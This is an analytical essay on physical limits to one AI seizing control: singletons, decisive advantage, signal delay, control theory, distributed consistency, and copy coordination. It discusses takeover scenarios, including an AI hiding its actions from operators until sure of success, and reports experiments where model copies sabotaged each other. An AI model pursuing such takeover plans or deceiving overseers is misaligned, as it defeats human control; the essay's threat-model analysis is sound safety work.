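# Physical limits on how far and how fast one AI could take control

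## State the claim: what it means for one AI to take control

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence, rather than any human government or group, gains control of the world. Writers disagree about whether it could happen, how long it would take and what "control" would mean. Some accounts describe a takeover within seconds, while others describe several years in which people hand more and more decisions to a system they can no longer overrule. The fast accounts can be checked against physical limits without a theory of intelligence, because any AI, however intelligent, runs on machines that draw power, sends signals that take time to arrive, and needs something in the physical world to carry out its decisions. But the claim being checked must be precise enough to be shown false, and "the AI takes over" is too vague.

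### Singletons and decisive advantages

The usual term for the end state is "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

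A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Even a moral code might qualify, if enough people adopted it and could enforce it on the rest. Bostrom also allows for a machine that is almost undetectable in daily life and only enforces a few background conditions. He insists that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

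Many arguments from physical delay show at most that an AI would not be one tightly unified mind, which Bostrom's definition of a singleton does not require. The usual reasoning is that an AI spread over several continents, thinking thousands of times faster than a person, would experience a long wait for every message between its parts. The parts would have to decide things on their own in the meantime, and would drift apart. But governors of old empires waited months for letters from the capital, and the empire held as long as none of them could break away. To rule out a singleton, delay would have to stop the highest level from settling disputes and putting down challengers, which is much harder to show.

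The usual route to an AI singleton is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) still uses the term, describing such an advantage as a means of forcibly stopping every other AI programme. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that what counts as one depends on the holder's situation, since a technology that would have won the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The same entry notes that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction. An AI that wrecked civilisation and perished with it would never have held a decisive strategic advantage.

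Whoever holds a decisive advantage may not use it. The United States came out of the Second World War as the only nuclear power and did not become a singleton. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that an AI might behave differently, because many human constraints, such as reluctance to stake everything on an even chance of doubling it, need not apply to a machine. It is also unclear whether the United States had a decisive advantage. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* hosted by Grace (2014), one participant thought a few early atom bombs, used without scruple, could have been enough. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would have survived the loss of some cities. Since people still disagreed about this case seventy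 years later, a scenario that merely asserts a decisive advantage leaves out the hard part, which is showing that the advantage would be decisive.

### Three claims to test

Takeover scenarios usually run together three separate achievements:

- **Claim 1:** within days, one AI can stop anyone from overriding it.
- **Claim 2:** within a few years, it directs the main affairs of the world, largely through people.
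- **Claim 3:** it can maintain and expand itself without people.

"Overriding" covers switching the system off, cutting its connections, retraining it or defeating it by force. "One AI" may mean many running copies of the same trained model, provided that they act together. Claim 1 is close to Bostrom's power to prevent threats, but adds a deadline. Claim 2 is close to his power of effective control. Claim 3 is not part of his definition of a singleton, so a singleton could depend on human labour for ever.

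| | Speed | Reach | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | Faster than the people and rival systems that could stop it | Everyone able to shut it down or defeat it | Only what already exists |
| Claim 2 | The pace at which institutions and armies act | Governments, large firms, infrastructure | Enough computing to advise or command them; people do most of the physical work |
| Claim 3 | No deadline | The whole chain from mines to chips and power stations | Robots and automated factories in very large numbers |

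The claims differ most in the hardware column. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that a new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. A takeover within days, as in Claim 1, would therefore have to rely on the computers, machines and people already in place, unless the AI could invent a way to produce things without a factory.

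Claim 2 requires far fewer robots than most people imagine. In the discussion that Grace hosted, participants brought up Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered empires of millions with a few hundred men each. Others objected that local rebels had joined the Spaniards in large numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, answered that an AI would have such help too. He said its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI as strategic adviser to one of them. The analogy shows that a small force can win by recruiting a large one, but it is less informative about speed and leaves out the smallpox that weakened both empires.

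None of the claims implies another. An AI might be impossible to switch off but govern nothing. An AI that ran most of the world's ministries by invitation could still be dismissed. A colony of self-repairing machines in a desert would satisfy Claim 3, but any air force could destroy it. In practice, however, an AI that depends on human workers is vulnerable if they refuse to work, so Claim 1 holds over the long run only if the AI can keep them working, through pay, deceit or force, or can do without them.

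### Four physical limits

Signal delay is the limit that people cite most often. Latency is the time a signal takes to arrive, and round-trip latency includes the reply. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second. A ship full of hard disks, for example, has enormous bandwidth but a latency of weeks. Engineers can keep adding bandwidth, but they cannot reduce latency below the time light takes to travel the distance, which is a fraction of a second between two places on Earth. How much this delay matters depends on the speed-up, the number of times faster than a human a machine mind thinks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a society of accelerating digital minds, whose members might see the physical world slow down tremendously. They would still depend on that world for more computing hardware.

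Energy is the next constraint. Every copy runs on chips that draw electricity, and every robot needs charging. Building a new power source also takes energy, and the source adds no net energy until it has generated that much.

Software can be copied almost at once, but the supply of hardware is limited because chips and robots have to be manufactured. The measure to watch is the doubling time, which is about fourteen years for something that grows by 5% a year. Ten doublings multiply a stock roughly a thousandfold, so even if the number of robots doubled every year, it would take a decade to go from ten thousand to ten million.

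Finally, the AI needs to act in the physical world. An actuator is anything that turns a decision into physical action, such as a robot, a drone, a valve or a person following instructions. Thinking faster shortens the planning but not the physical work, so a plan drawn up in a second may still take a month to carry out.

In 2026, AI systems are far better at intellectual work than at physical work, so an AI that needed manual tasks done would mostly have to rely on people. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, describes AI systems that produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics. Researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, and the models' hacking abilities led the US government to place temporary export controls on one of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy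 Works*, found robots delivering food in several cities and picking goods in warehouses, but most tasks that require handling or assembling objects remained in the laboratory. In the best furniture-assembly demonstration they could find, a robot held the planks of a simple shelf in place while a human drove all the screws.

### Who expects what

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, which he thinks is "more likely true than not". His main evidence is the historical trend from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. He thinks better surveillance and AI might help a singleton to form, while cryptography might hinder some kinds. The hypothesis does not support fast AI takeover, though people often quote it for that purpose, because it sets no date and would be true even if the singleton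 were a world federation founded in 2900.

The claim about speed comes from Bostrom's 2014 book, as quoted by the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Bostrom classifies takeoffs, the transitions from roughly human-level to vastly greater machine intelligence, by how long they last. He considers a fast takeoff (minutes to days) or a moderate one (months to years) more likely than one that takes decades. He expects a single project to gain a decisive strategic advantage unless there is extensive collaboration beforehand.

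Hanson accepts that machines will come to do nearly all mental work better than people, and that growth may speed up a great deal. But he doubts that one small project could outgrow everybody else put together, when everybody else is also trying to innovate and can buy most of the same tools. He compares the idea to someone in the year 1000 hearing that "industry" is coming and picturing a blacksmith forging one and waving it about in the town square. Industry actually took thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Hanson (2023) made the point again in *What are reasonable AI fears?*, arguing that advances rarely come in very large lumps and that one project can rarely keep a powerful technology secret for long. His 2014 guess that software might rival human abilities "in centuries" has aged badly, but his argument that gains spread among rivals doesn't depend on that guess or on physics.

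Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects something much more abrupt. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated a forecast by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Under that forecast, the world would get a visible warning. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay near 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". Part of his reasoning is that an AI able to hide most of its actions from its operators would wait, and only one sure of hiding all of them would try to take control.

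The three seconds are therefore less informative than they sound, because they cover only the visible end of a process that could have taken months to prepare. Anyone testing a scenario against "within days" has to decide when to start counting. The physical limits also apply to the preparation. But factory lead times would hardly matter if, as Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a sufficiently powerful mind with even a modest channel to the outside world would easily reach overpowering capabilities "independent of human infrastructure".

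*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), the newest sceptical reply, challenges that step by comparing simulated agents that search for productive actions. When the remaining tasks were easy, superintelligence gave a speed advantage of only 1.8 times, because even an agent choosing at random soon found something useful. When 75% of the options were noise, the advantage rose to 7.5 times because the ordinary agent became slower, while the superintelligent agent took 13 steps instead of 12. The paper concludes that anyone whose scenario needs new physical technology must explain how the necessary experiments could finish quickly. These ratios depend on the settings of a toy model, so they don't estimate what a real system could do. The demand for an explanation still seems fair, but it applies only to scenarios that need an invention.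 An AI that worked through existing computers and willing people might not need one.

For a long time, the physical side of the dispute had few numbers. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Epoch AI could think of only one person, Damon Binder, who had publicly worked through what an economy with abundant robot labour could build. He had designed a minimal solar power system that could double on the scale of weeks. Binder has since calculated from US industrial data that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, though the first doubling, starting from today's factories, would take several years. The two estimates differ largely because the solar system is designed for robot labour, while the economy-wide figure assumes the production methods of 2017. Denain and Rivière counted about 16,000 humanoid robots made in 2025.

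### The commonest mistake

The most common error in these arguments is to refute one of the three claims and treat all three as refuted. For example, a post on the blog of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, argues that killing all humans would be suicide for an AI, because people run the power grid and make the chips, which wear out in five to seven years. This is a strong objection to the idea of an AI that kills everyone next week. It counts against Claim 3 in the near term, but not against an AI that keeps the engineers alive and working. The post does consider that possibility, and answers that it would be hard to win the cooperation of all the necessary people. That is a separate argument about persuasion and force, and the point about chip lifetimes doesn't support it.

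Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics for years, distinguishes between an AI taking control and an AI no longer needing human labour. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, he gives a median estimate of 50 years for AI that needs no human labour. But he grants that an AI could in theory run a whole society a decade or more before that if people were willing to wear cameras and earpieces and do as they were told, though he hopes they would refuse. Cotra expects that machines will more likely than not manage without people within ten years, but in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she also calls it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep robust control while they still depended on humans for key physical tasks.

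People also make this mistake in reverse. They show that a model running as thousands of copies in a dozen countries would be very hard to switch off, then write as if it already governed those countries. Yudkowsky's scenario is unusual in that its parts depend on each other, because his AI becomes independent of human infrastructure before it strikes. Evidence that independence must take decades would therefore refute his scenario but barely weaken Kokotajlo's, in which people do the fighting.

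## Work out the signal delay

No signal travels faster than light in a vacuum, which covers about 300,000 km per second. Most long-distance data travels as light through glass fibre, which slows it by about a third. *Disjoint in Name Only* (2026), a study of internet cables that fail together, uses a speed of about 204,000 km/s, so each millisecond of round-trip latency corresponds to 102 km of cable. Rounding to 200,000 km/s makes the sums easier and changes the results by only 2%.

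The far side of the Earth is about 20,000 km away along the surface. A signal in fibre needs at least 0.1 seconds to get there and 0.2 seconds for the round trip. In a vacuum the round trip would take 0.13 seconds. Laser links between satellites come close to that, apart from the detour up to orbit and back. As long as signals go round the planet rather than through it, no technology can remove much more than a third of the fibre delay.

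### Measured delays

Real delays are longer than the minimum. *Matisse* (2025), which maps internet latency in the United States, sets a lower bound on the delay between each pair of places by dividing the shortest distance over the Earth's surface by two-thirds of the speed of light. The table compares the same bound with median round trips that Microsoft measured between its data centres in June 2025.

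| Route | Distance | Minimum round trip in fibre | Measured round trip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London–Virginia | 5,900 km | 59 ms | 79 ms | 1.3 |
| Virginia–Sydney | 15,700 km | 157 ms | 201 ms | 1.3 |
| London–Sydney | 17,000 km | 170 ms | 247 ms | 1.5 |
| São Paulo–Mumbai | 13,800 km | 138 ms | 348 ms | 2.5 |
| Johannesburg–Auckland | 12,200 km | 122 ms | 393 ms | 3.2 |

Johannesburg is closer to Auckland than London is to Sydney, but a signal takes 60% longer to make the round trip between them, probably because the traffic detours through Asia or Europe. On well-run networks, the length of the cable route seems to explain most of the delay beyond the minimum for the straight-line distance. *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* (2018) compared delays between 53 pairs of cities on Internet2, an American research network, with the time light takes to travel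 along the actual cables. The median delay was only about 2% longer, so the switching equipment added very little.

Signals took longer on the public internet. *Towards a Speed of Light Internet* (2015) found that even the fastest test signals took 3.2 times as long as light would in a vacuum over the shortest path. Glass fibre slows light by a factor of 1.5, and indirect routes account for much of the rest. Fetching a web page took 35 times as long as light would, because computers have to look up addresses and set up connections before any content arrives. An AI with permanent links between its sites could skip most of those steps, so the test signals' round-trip time is the right figure to use for it.

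These figures also assume intact cables. *Disjoint in Name Only* reports that four cable systems failed at nearly the same time off Côte d'Ivoire in March 2024, probably because of an undersea rock slide. After a break like that, messages take a longer route or don't arrive.

### Delay for a fast mind

A fast mind gets more thinking done while it waits for a reply. To find out how long the wait would seem to it, multiply:

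**felt delay = speed-up × round-trip latency**

| Speed-up | Far side of the Earth (0.2 s) | London–Virginia (79 ms) | Across a 1 km site (0.01 ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 seconds | 0.08 seconds | 0.00001 seconds |
| 100 | 20 seconds | 8 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 13 minutes | 0.1 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 2.3 days | 22 hours | 10 seconds |

Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes a passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* about a mind sped up 10,000 times. It could read a book in a few seconds, and would watch a dropped teacup sink towards the carpet for several hours. "Several hours" is an exaggeration, since a cup dropped from one metre lands after 0.45 seconds, which such a mind would experience as an hour and a quarter. Bostrom's book also says that very fast minds that often need to talk to each other might move into computers in the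 same building.

Figures for even higher speed-ups need checking, because it is easy to be wrong by a factor of ten or more. At a speed-up of a billion, light travels 30 cm per felt second, not 3 metres, and a ten-second file transfer feels like about 320 years, not hundreds of thousands.

Current language models are far slower than this. They produce text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of a word, so a person speaking at 150 words a minute produces about 3.3 tokens a second. In autumn 2026, *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*, from the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, listed 66 tokens a second for the first model and 69 for the second at their highest effort settings. That is about 20 times the speed of speech, so the longest round trip on Earth would be like a four-second delay in a human conversation.

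Models run faster on special hardware. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, about 225 times the speed of speech. VentureBeat (2026) reported 981 tokens a second for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. At those speeds, a model could produce as much text during a signal's round trip to the far side of the Earth as a person speaks in 45 to 60 seconds.

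Speech is only a rough measure for comparison, since people think faster than they talk and models often write long hidden reasoning before they answer. In the Artificial Analysis comparison, GPT-6 Astra took 265 seconds to produce its first token at its highest setting, so a network delay of 0.2 seconds would have increased the wait by less than a thousandth. Generating text faster also doesn't speed up the other parts of a task. Cerebras (2026), the chipmaker behind the Ultrafast service, found that the model finished a sample of professional tasks 5.6 times faster on Ultrafast than on the standard service, although Ultrafast produces tokens up to 14 times faster.

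By the same measure, a speed-up of 10,000 would take 33,000 tokens a second. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Efficient LLM Inference* that future chips could easily run large language models at more than 2,000 tokens a second per user, but concluded that 10,000 tokens a second would require smaller models, shorter inputs or other algorithmic advances. The last two rows of the table therefore describe minds well beyond the systems of 2026. Algorithms may improve quickly, but anyone whose argument needs a speed-up of a million should explain how it would be achieved.

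An AI can also grow more capable by running more copies of itself, without lengthening the felt delay. A million copies at 20 times human speed would each wait what feels like four seconds for a reply from the far side of the world. More copies can't always replace speed. *Superintelligence 5*, notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example that one person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times faster, while ten people searching in parallel are only a bit faster than one. But much of governing can be done in parallel, so an AI that wanted to govern might have little reason to think a million times faster than people.

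### Latency and bandwidth

Better networks add only bandwidth, so they won't remove the delay. Sandberg (2018) argues in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that computing is still far from its physical limits, while communication already runs at its top speed, the speed of light. So as minds get faster, the same delay will tend to feel longer to them.

Suppose an AI sends a copy of itself to another continent. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, is 8 trillion bits. Sending it takes 80 seconds over a link that carries 100 billion bits per second, or 8 seconds over ten such links. A short order of 1,000 bytes goes onto one link in less than a ten-millionth of a second and then takes up to 0.1 seconds to arrive, so extra bandwidth would barely speed up a conversation made of such short messages.

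A fast mind would notice both the signal delay and the limited bandwidth. To a mind sped up a million times, a link that carries 100 billion bits per second would seem to carry only 100,000, not much more than a telephone modem of the 1990s. The link's owner could increase the bandwidth by laying more cable.

### How large one mind can be

Delay limits the size of a mind if its parts must work closely together. Suppose a signal takes about 10 ms to cross a human brain. Light in fibre travels 2,000 km in that time, so a machine mind running at human speed could be that wide with no more delay between its parts than a brain has. A mind running 1,000 times faster would have to fit within 2 km, because its signals would have only a thousandth of the time to cross it, and one running a million times faster would have to fit within 2 metres.

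The starting figure for signal delay in the brain is uncertain. Sandberg's blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives a range from a few milliseconds to 100 ms. With a delay of 100 ms, a human-speed mind could reach the far side of the Earth. Sandberg's more general test is the ratio of the signal delay to the time one local processing step takes. He gets a ratio between 0.1 and 10 for the brain, whose neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, and about 0.3 for a microprocessor.

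If the ratio of signal delay to step time has to stay near 1, a spherical computer can have a radius of at most *tc*/2, where *t* is the time for one step and *c* is the speed of light, or *tc*/4 if each step needs a reply. With steps of a billionth of a second, these limits are about 15 and 7.5 centimetres. A computer the size of the Earth, with signals going straight through it at the speed of light, could run about 25 steps a second.

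Sandberg's "The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects", announced by Hanson (1999) in *New Article at Journal of Transhumanism*, covers limits on density, speed, size, heat and communication. Size causes problems besides delay. In one of the paper's designs, a giant sphere called Zeus, the links between processors fill more than 99.9% of the volume, even though only 1% of the links are long-range.

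For language models, engineers have more exact numbers. A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and chips that share the work within a layer have to combine their results before they can go on. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a simple formula for the time per token when *N* chips share the work:

**time per token = 2 × L × r × h × (√N − 1) + M / (N × B)**

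Here *L* is the number of layers, *r* the number of times per layer that the chips combine results (about 4), *h* the time for one message between neighbouring chips (about a millionth of a second), *M* the size of the model in bytes and *B* the rate at which one chip reads its memory. Adding chips shrinks the second term, because each chip has less to read, but increases the first. The fastest arrangement uses (M / (L × r × h × B))^(2/3) chips.

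Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and occupies 140 GB. On chips that read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, the formula predicts that it runs fastest on about 26 chips, at about 240 tokens a second. Adding more chips would slow it down. If the chips were further apart, the optimal number would fall, reaching one when *h* is about 130 millionths of a second, which corresponds to 26 km of fibre. Beyond that distance, sharing the work within a layer no longer speeds the model up. Erdil calls this version of the formula crude, but its predictions were within about a factor of two of the speeds that companies achieved. Davies and colleagues similarly conclude that unless chips can combine results in about a millionth of a second, their fast memory is largely wasted.

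A model's machines can be much farther apart if the model is split between layers. Cerebras splits GPT-5.6 Sol this way, with each machine holding some of the layers and passing only its result to the next. Each token still depends on the one before it, so a signal must travel around the whole chain for every token. If a model's two halves are 1,500 km apart, delay alone limits it to about 67 tokens a second, roughly the speed of the leading models. At 750 tokens a second, the halves can be at most 133 km apart.

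A single copy with one half in London and the other in Virginia could produce up to 12 tokens a second, which is faster than a person talks. Methods that produce several tokens per pass would raise that limit, and computing time would lower it. Except in training, which can join distant sites in other ways, there is little reason to split a copy between sites, because each site can hold a complete one. A worldwide AI would more likely be many compact copies that send each other messages.

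### Does a fast mind have to split?

Some people argue from felt delay that a fast AI spread over several continents would drift apart into separate agents. They also argue from history that separated groups developed different languages and cultures when news travelled on foot or by horse, and that the telegraph and the internet reversed this by cutting the delay to a fraction of a second. On this view, if minds became a million times faster, that fraction of a second would again be a long delay relative to their thinking.

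The physical half of this argument is sound, because a mind with a speed-up of a million can't think as one unit across an ocean. But the historical comparison is weaker than it looks, because a wait that feels like 2.3 days is short by historical standards. The speed-up would have to be about 26 million for a round trip on Earth to feel like a two-month wait for a letter from an imperial capital. At a billion, a reply would seem to take more than six years, and the comparison with the age of letters would support those who expect a split, but nothing in the performance of current models suggests such a speed.

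In the post on Jupiter brains, Sandberg also replies that a large system can consist of smaller ones that are tightly synchronised inside and exchange messages with each other more slowly. The whole system may then deal with the outside world at a comfortable pace, even though the world seems frozen to its members. If the top level of a worldwide AI made only one decision per second, it could wait for several round trips to the far side of the Earth each time and still make 86,400 decisions a day, which is more than all but a few human governments need from the top.

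When a fast mind waits 2.3 days of felt time for an answer, only 0.2 seconds of world time pass, and confusing the two is a common mistake. The delay gives people no extra time to switch the AI off, since a person needs about 0.2 seconds just to react to a flash of light, and a committee needs hours. The wait might not hinder the AI either, because a program can pause or do other work until the reply arrives. Claim 1 has a deadline of days, and a round trip takes less than one part in 400,000 of a day.

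The same confusion can make an AI look more powerful than it is. In the passage Milan quotes, Bostrom writes that a mind sped up a million times could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic is right, but the mind would experience more than 80,000 years while waiting for the result of a month-long experiment. Sandberg notes that fast decisions may be worse when there is little data to base them on.

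Delay matters much more against an opponent that thinks just as fast and is closer to the action. A defensive program running beside a power station can respond within a millisecond, while an order from across the Atlantic takes about 40 ms to arrive. If the defender thinks 10,000 times faster than a human, that delay gives it the equivalent of nearly seven minutes to act before the order arrives. An attacking AI would have to leave such decisions to a local copy, and would control the outcome only as far as that copy followed the central AI's goals.

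## Sort decisions into central and local ones

A distant AI that has to leave a power station's split-second decisions to a local copy can still decide how much power the station should produce next month. Anyone judging a takeover scenario needs to know which decisions the AI would have to delegate, and whether it would still count as a singleton in Bostrom's sense if it delegated them.

### Runaway processes

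Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems by measuring and correcting them, supplies a simple limit. Suppose a disturbance *x* grows in proportion to its own size, at a rate *a*:

**dx/dt = ax**

Left alone, it grows by a factor of about 2.7 in every period of 1/*a* seconds. A controller measures *x* and pushes back in proportion, with strength *k*. If the measurement is *τ* seconds old by the time the correction takes effect, the equation becomes:

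**dx/dt = ax(t) − kx(t − τ)**

Without delay, any *k* greater than *a* brings the disturbance down to zero. With delay, the controller pushes against the disturbance as it was *τ* seconds ago. A strong push then overshoots and sets off swings that keep getting larger. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, give the longest delay that each strength can tolerate, which is arccos(*a*/*k*)/√(*k*² − *a*²). A push twice as strong as the growth tolerates a delay of 0.6/*a*, and one ten times as strong only 0.15/*a*. The gentlest push that works at all tolerates almost 1/*a*, and nothing does better. Control of this kind is therefore possible only if:

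**aτ < 1**

In other words, the delay has to be shorter than about 1.44 doubling times. This delay is the round trip, because the measurement has to reach the centre and the correction has to come back. The round trip to the far side of the Earth takes 0.2 seconds, so a centre there can't control anything that doubles in less than about 0.14 seconds. The growth times in the table are round figures for illustration.

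| Process | Time to grow 2.7-fold | *aτ* at 0.2 s | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical fault | 20 ms | 10 | Only a local device |
| Market crash | 10 seconds | 0.02 | The centre |
| Overheating vat in a factory | 1 minute | 0.003 | The centre |
| Epidemic that doubles every 3 days | 4.3 days | 0.0000005 | The centre |

Grid operators already leave electrical faults to local relays, which trip a circuit breaker within about a tenth of a second without a command from the operators. But the operators choose the relays' settings in advance. A worldwide AI could likewise set policy centrally and have local systems carry it out.

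Markets and factories contain faster processes than the table suggests. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share indexes fell by several per cent within minutes, while trading programs reacted to each other in milliseconds. The futures exchange's computer paused trading in the main contract for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. A controller in Sydney could have ordered that pause but could not have steered the trading from one millisecond to the next. In a factory, a robot one metre tall that starts to tip gets 2.7 times further off balance about every third of a second. For a controller on the far side of the Earth, *aτ* is then 0.6. By the simple equation, that controller could only just keep the robot upright, and only with a push less than twice as strong as the growth.

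Signal delay doesn't matter for the epidemic, but other delays do. People infected today may not show up in the statistics for a week. With a doubling time of three days, a seven-day delay gives an *aτ* of 1.6, so a health authority that tightens its rules only in proportion to last week's cases will fail. An AI's thinking time also adds to the delay. If it reasoned for 265 seconds before answering, as GPT-6 Astra did at its highest setting, *aτ* for the market crash would rise to about 27. So an AI would need quick, simple programs for urgent matters even if everything it controlled were in the same building.

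A controller can work around the limit by acting on a forecast. It uses the latest measurement and the corrections already on their way to predict where the process will be when the next correction arrives, and bases that correction on the prediction. According to *An LMI Condition for the Robustness of Constant-Delay Linear Predictor Feedback* (2019), this method can control unstable processes despite large delays.

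But the forecast must be accurate, because any error in it grows by a factor of *e*^(*aτ*) before a correction based on newer data can arrive. That factor is 1.02 for the market crash and 22,000 for the electrical fault. *Robust Predictor Feedback for Discrete-Time Systems with Input Delays* (2012) shows in a worked example that the tolerable modelling error shrinks rapidly as the delay increases, and attributes this to the delay rather than the forecasting method. A more intelligent AI would forecast better and could therefore control more from the centre. But no forecast can predict a lightning strike that comes after the last measurement, and human opponents can deliberately act unpredictably.

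### One record for many sites

Copies at different sites may also need to act on the same facts. Suppose a worldwide AI has an account holding 100 million dollars, which its copies in London and Sydney can both spend. The cable between them breaks, and each copy gets an urgent request for 80 million. If both pay, they spend 160 million, which is more than the account holds. If either waits for the repair, its request goes unanswered until then.

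While a network is split and losing messages between sites, a system has to give up either consistency (every reader sees the latest change) or availability (every working site answers every request). The computer scientists Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002 that no design can avoid this choice. Engineers call their result the CAP theorem, after consistency, availability and partition tolerance (the system copes with such a split).

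Daniel Abadi, a database researcher, pointed out in 2012 that designers have to trade latency against consistency even when the cable works. The London copy can check with Sydney before it pays, which takes about a quarter of a second, or it can pay at once and risk that the Sydney copy has just spent the money.

AI agents already run into this problem. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) had groups of agents, each serving a different person, arrange a shared food order or booking in which one person had a special request. In at least 94% of the completed orders, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request beforehand or had it from its own user. But the request had entered that agent's working context in only 47% to 67% of those orders. The researchers then reran failed Claude Opus 5 runs, blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages.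 With the block, 73% of the orders honoured the request, compared with 46% when the same runs were repeated without it.

An AI can avoid much of the waiting by dividing authority in advance. If its sites in London and Sydney may each spend up to 50 million without asking, they cannot overdraw the account, even if the cable between them is cut. But neither site can meet a request for 80 million alone.

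Some matters can't be divided, and Google's Spanner database shows what keeping a single worldwide record of them requires. Spanner keeps each piece of data at several sites, one of which acts as leader. A change counts once a majority of the sites has confirmed it. If the network splits, the side with the majority carries on and the other side stops accepting changes, so two conflicting versions can't arise. Google equips its data centres with GPS receivers and atomic clocks to put changes in the right order. Each clock reading is an interval that contains the true time, and Spanner waits until the whole interval has passed before it confirms a change.

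Google's engineers reported in 2012 that the clocks were usually uncertain by 1 to 7 ms. In the company's advertising database, which had copies on both coasts of the United States, a change took 72 ms on average if one leader site could approve it and 103 ms if several had to agree. The clocks therefore caused only a small part of the wait. Eric Brewer, who first conjectured the CAP theorem, wrote in 2017 that Spanner gives up availability when the network splits. But Google's private network splits so rarely that Spanner was available more than 99.999% of the time, which means it was down for less than about five minutes a year.

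The majority doesn't have to include the most distant site. With sites in Virginia, London and Sydney, a leader in Virginia needs confirmation from only one other site. It can act on London's, which arrives after 79 ms, without waiting for Sydney's, which takes 201 ms. Even if every decision had to wait for the one before it, the system could make about a million decisions a day. An AI that wanted to remain a single agent would need this procedure for only a few decisions, such as who commands the copies and which version of the model they run.

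The weak point of this arrangement is the cable, because anyone who cuts off a site forces the copies there either to stop or to act on old orders. This matters for Claim 1, under which the AI has to withstand people trying to override it.

### Do identical copies act as one?

A shared record can give all copies the same facts and orders, but writers disagree about whether the copies would then work toward the same goals.

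Copies of one model can coordinate more easily than human officials, because they have the same parameters and each can work out what the others would do in a given situation without exchanging messages. Shared aims would also make coordination easier. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, argued in a 2019 essay, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, that companies gain from size but stop growing at some point because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Much of that cost comes from conflicting aims, as when employees hide their mistakes and owners pay for audits to find them. If all the workers were AIs that shared the chief executive's aims, nearly all of these costs would disappear and the company could become much bigger. The same reasoning applies to governments, whose rulers have always had to watch their own officials.

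Dai's argument is strong, but it covers only the problems that come from conflicting aims. Copies with the same aims would still face delays and know different things. Copies that think alike can also all make the same choice when they would do better to split up. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave nine agents one job each and a choice of two servers, one with room for six jobs and the other for two. All nine read the same evidence that the larger server had recovered from a failure, and none could see what the others chose. With four of the five models tested, nearly every agent picked the larger server, so the group finished only about six of the eight jobs it could have done.

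In a follow-up test, the researchers gave each agent a different random number without explaining its purpose. With two of the four models, the agents used the numbers to spread out, which raised the average to 7.25 jobs. With the other two, nearly all the agents still chose the same server. A rule that assigned each agent to a server by its number brought the average to 7.46 with the two models that followed it exactly. The researchers told each agent only to finish its own job, so the experiment tests a shared way of choosing rather than a shared goal. Still, an AI could easily give every copy a serial number and a rule for using it, and the copies could then divide up work without exchanging messages.

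Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the same uniformity. When 30 agents started work on a software project at the same time, 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. If one copy makes a bad decision, many others will probably make it too. Uniformity also helps an opponent who has the model, such as its developer, who can run another copy to help predict what the rest will do.

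Shared parameters don't guarantee shared aims, either. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The copies took each other for saboteurs and retaliated with sabotage. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, but most runs with two older models ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. A language model's aims depend heavily on its instructions. A worldwide AI made of such copies would have to control which instructions reach them, and its opponents could try to insert their own.

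Copies also learn different things. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while the decisive facts were divided among them. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so in about 85% of cases, and groups of other models in 17% to 36%.

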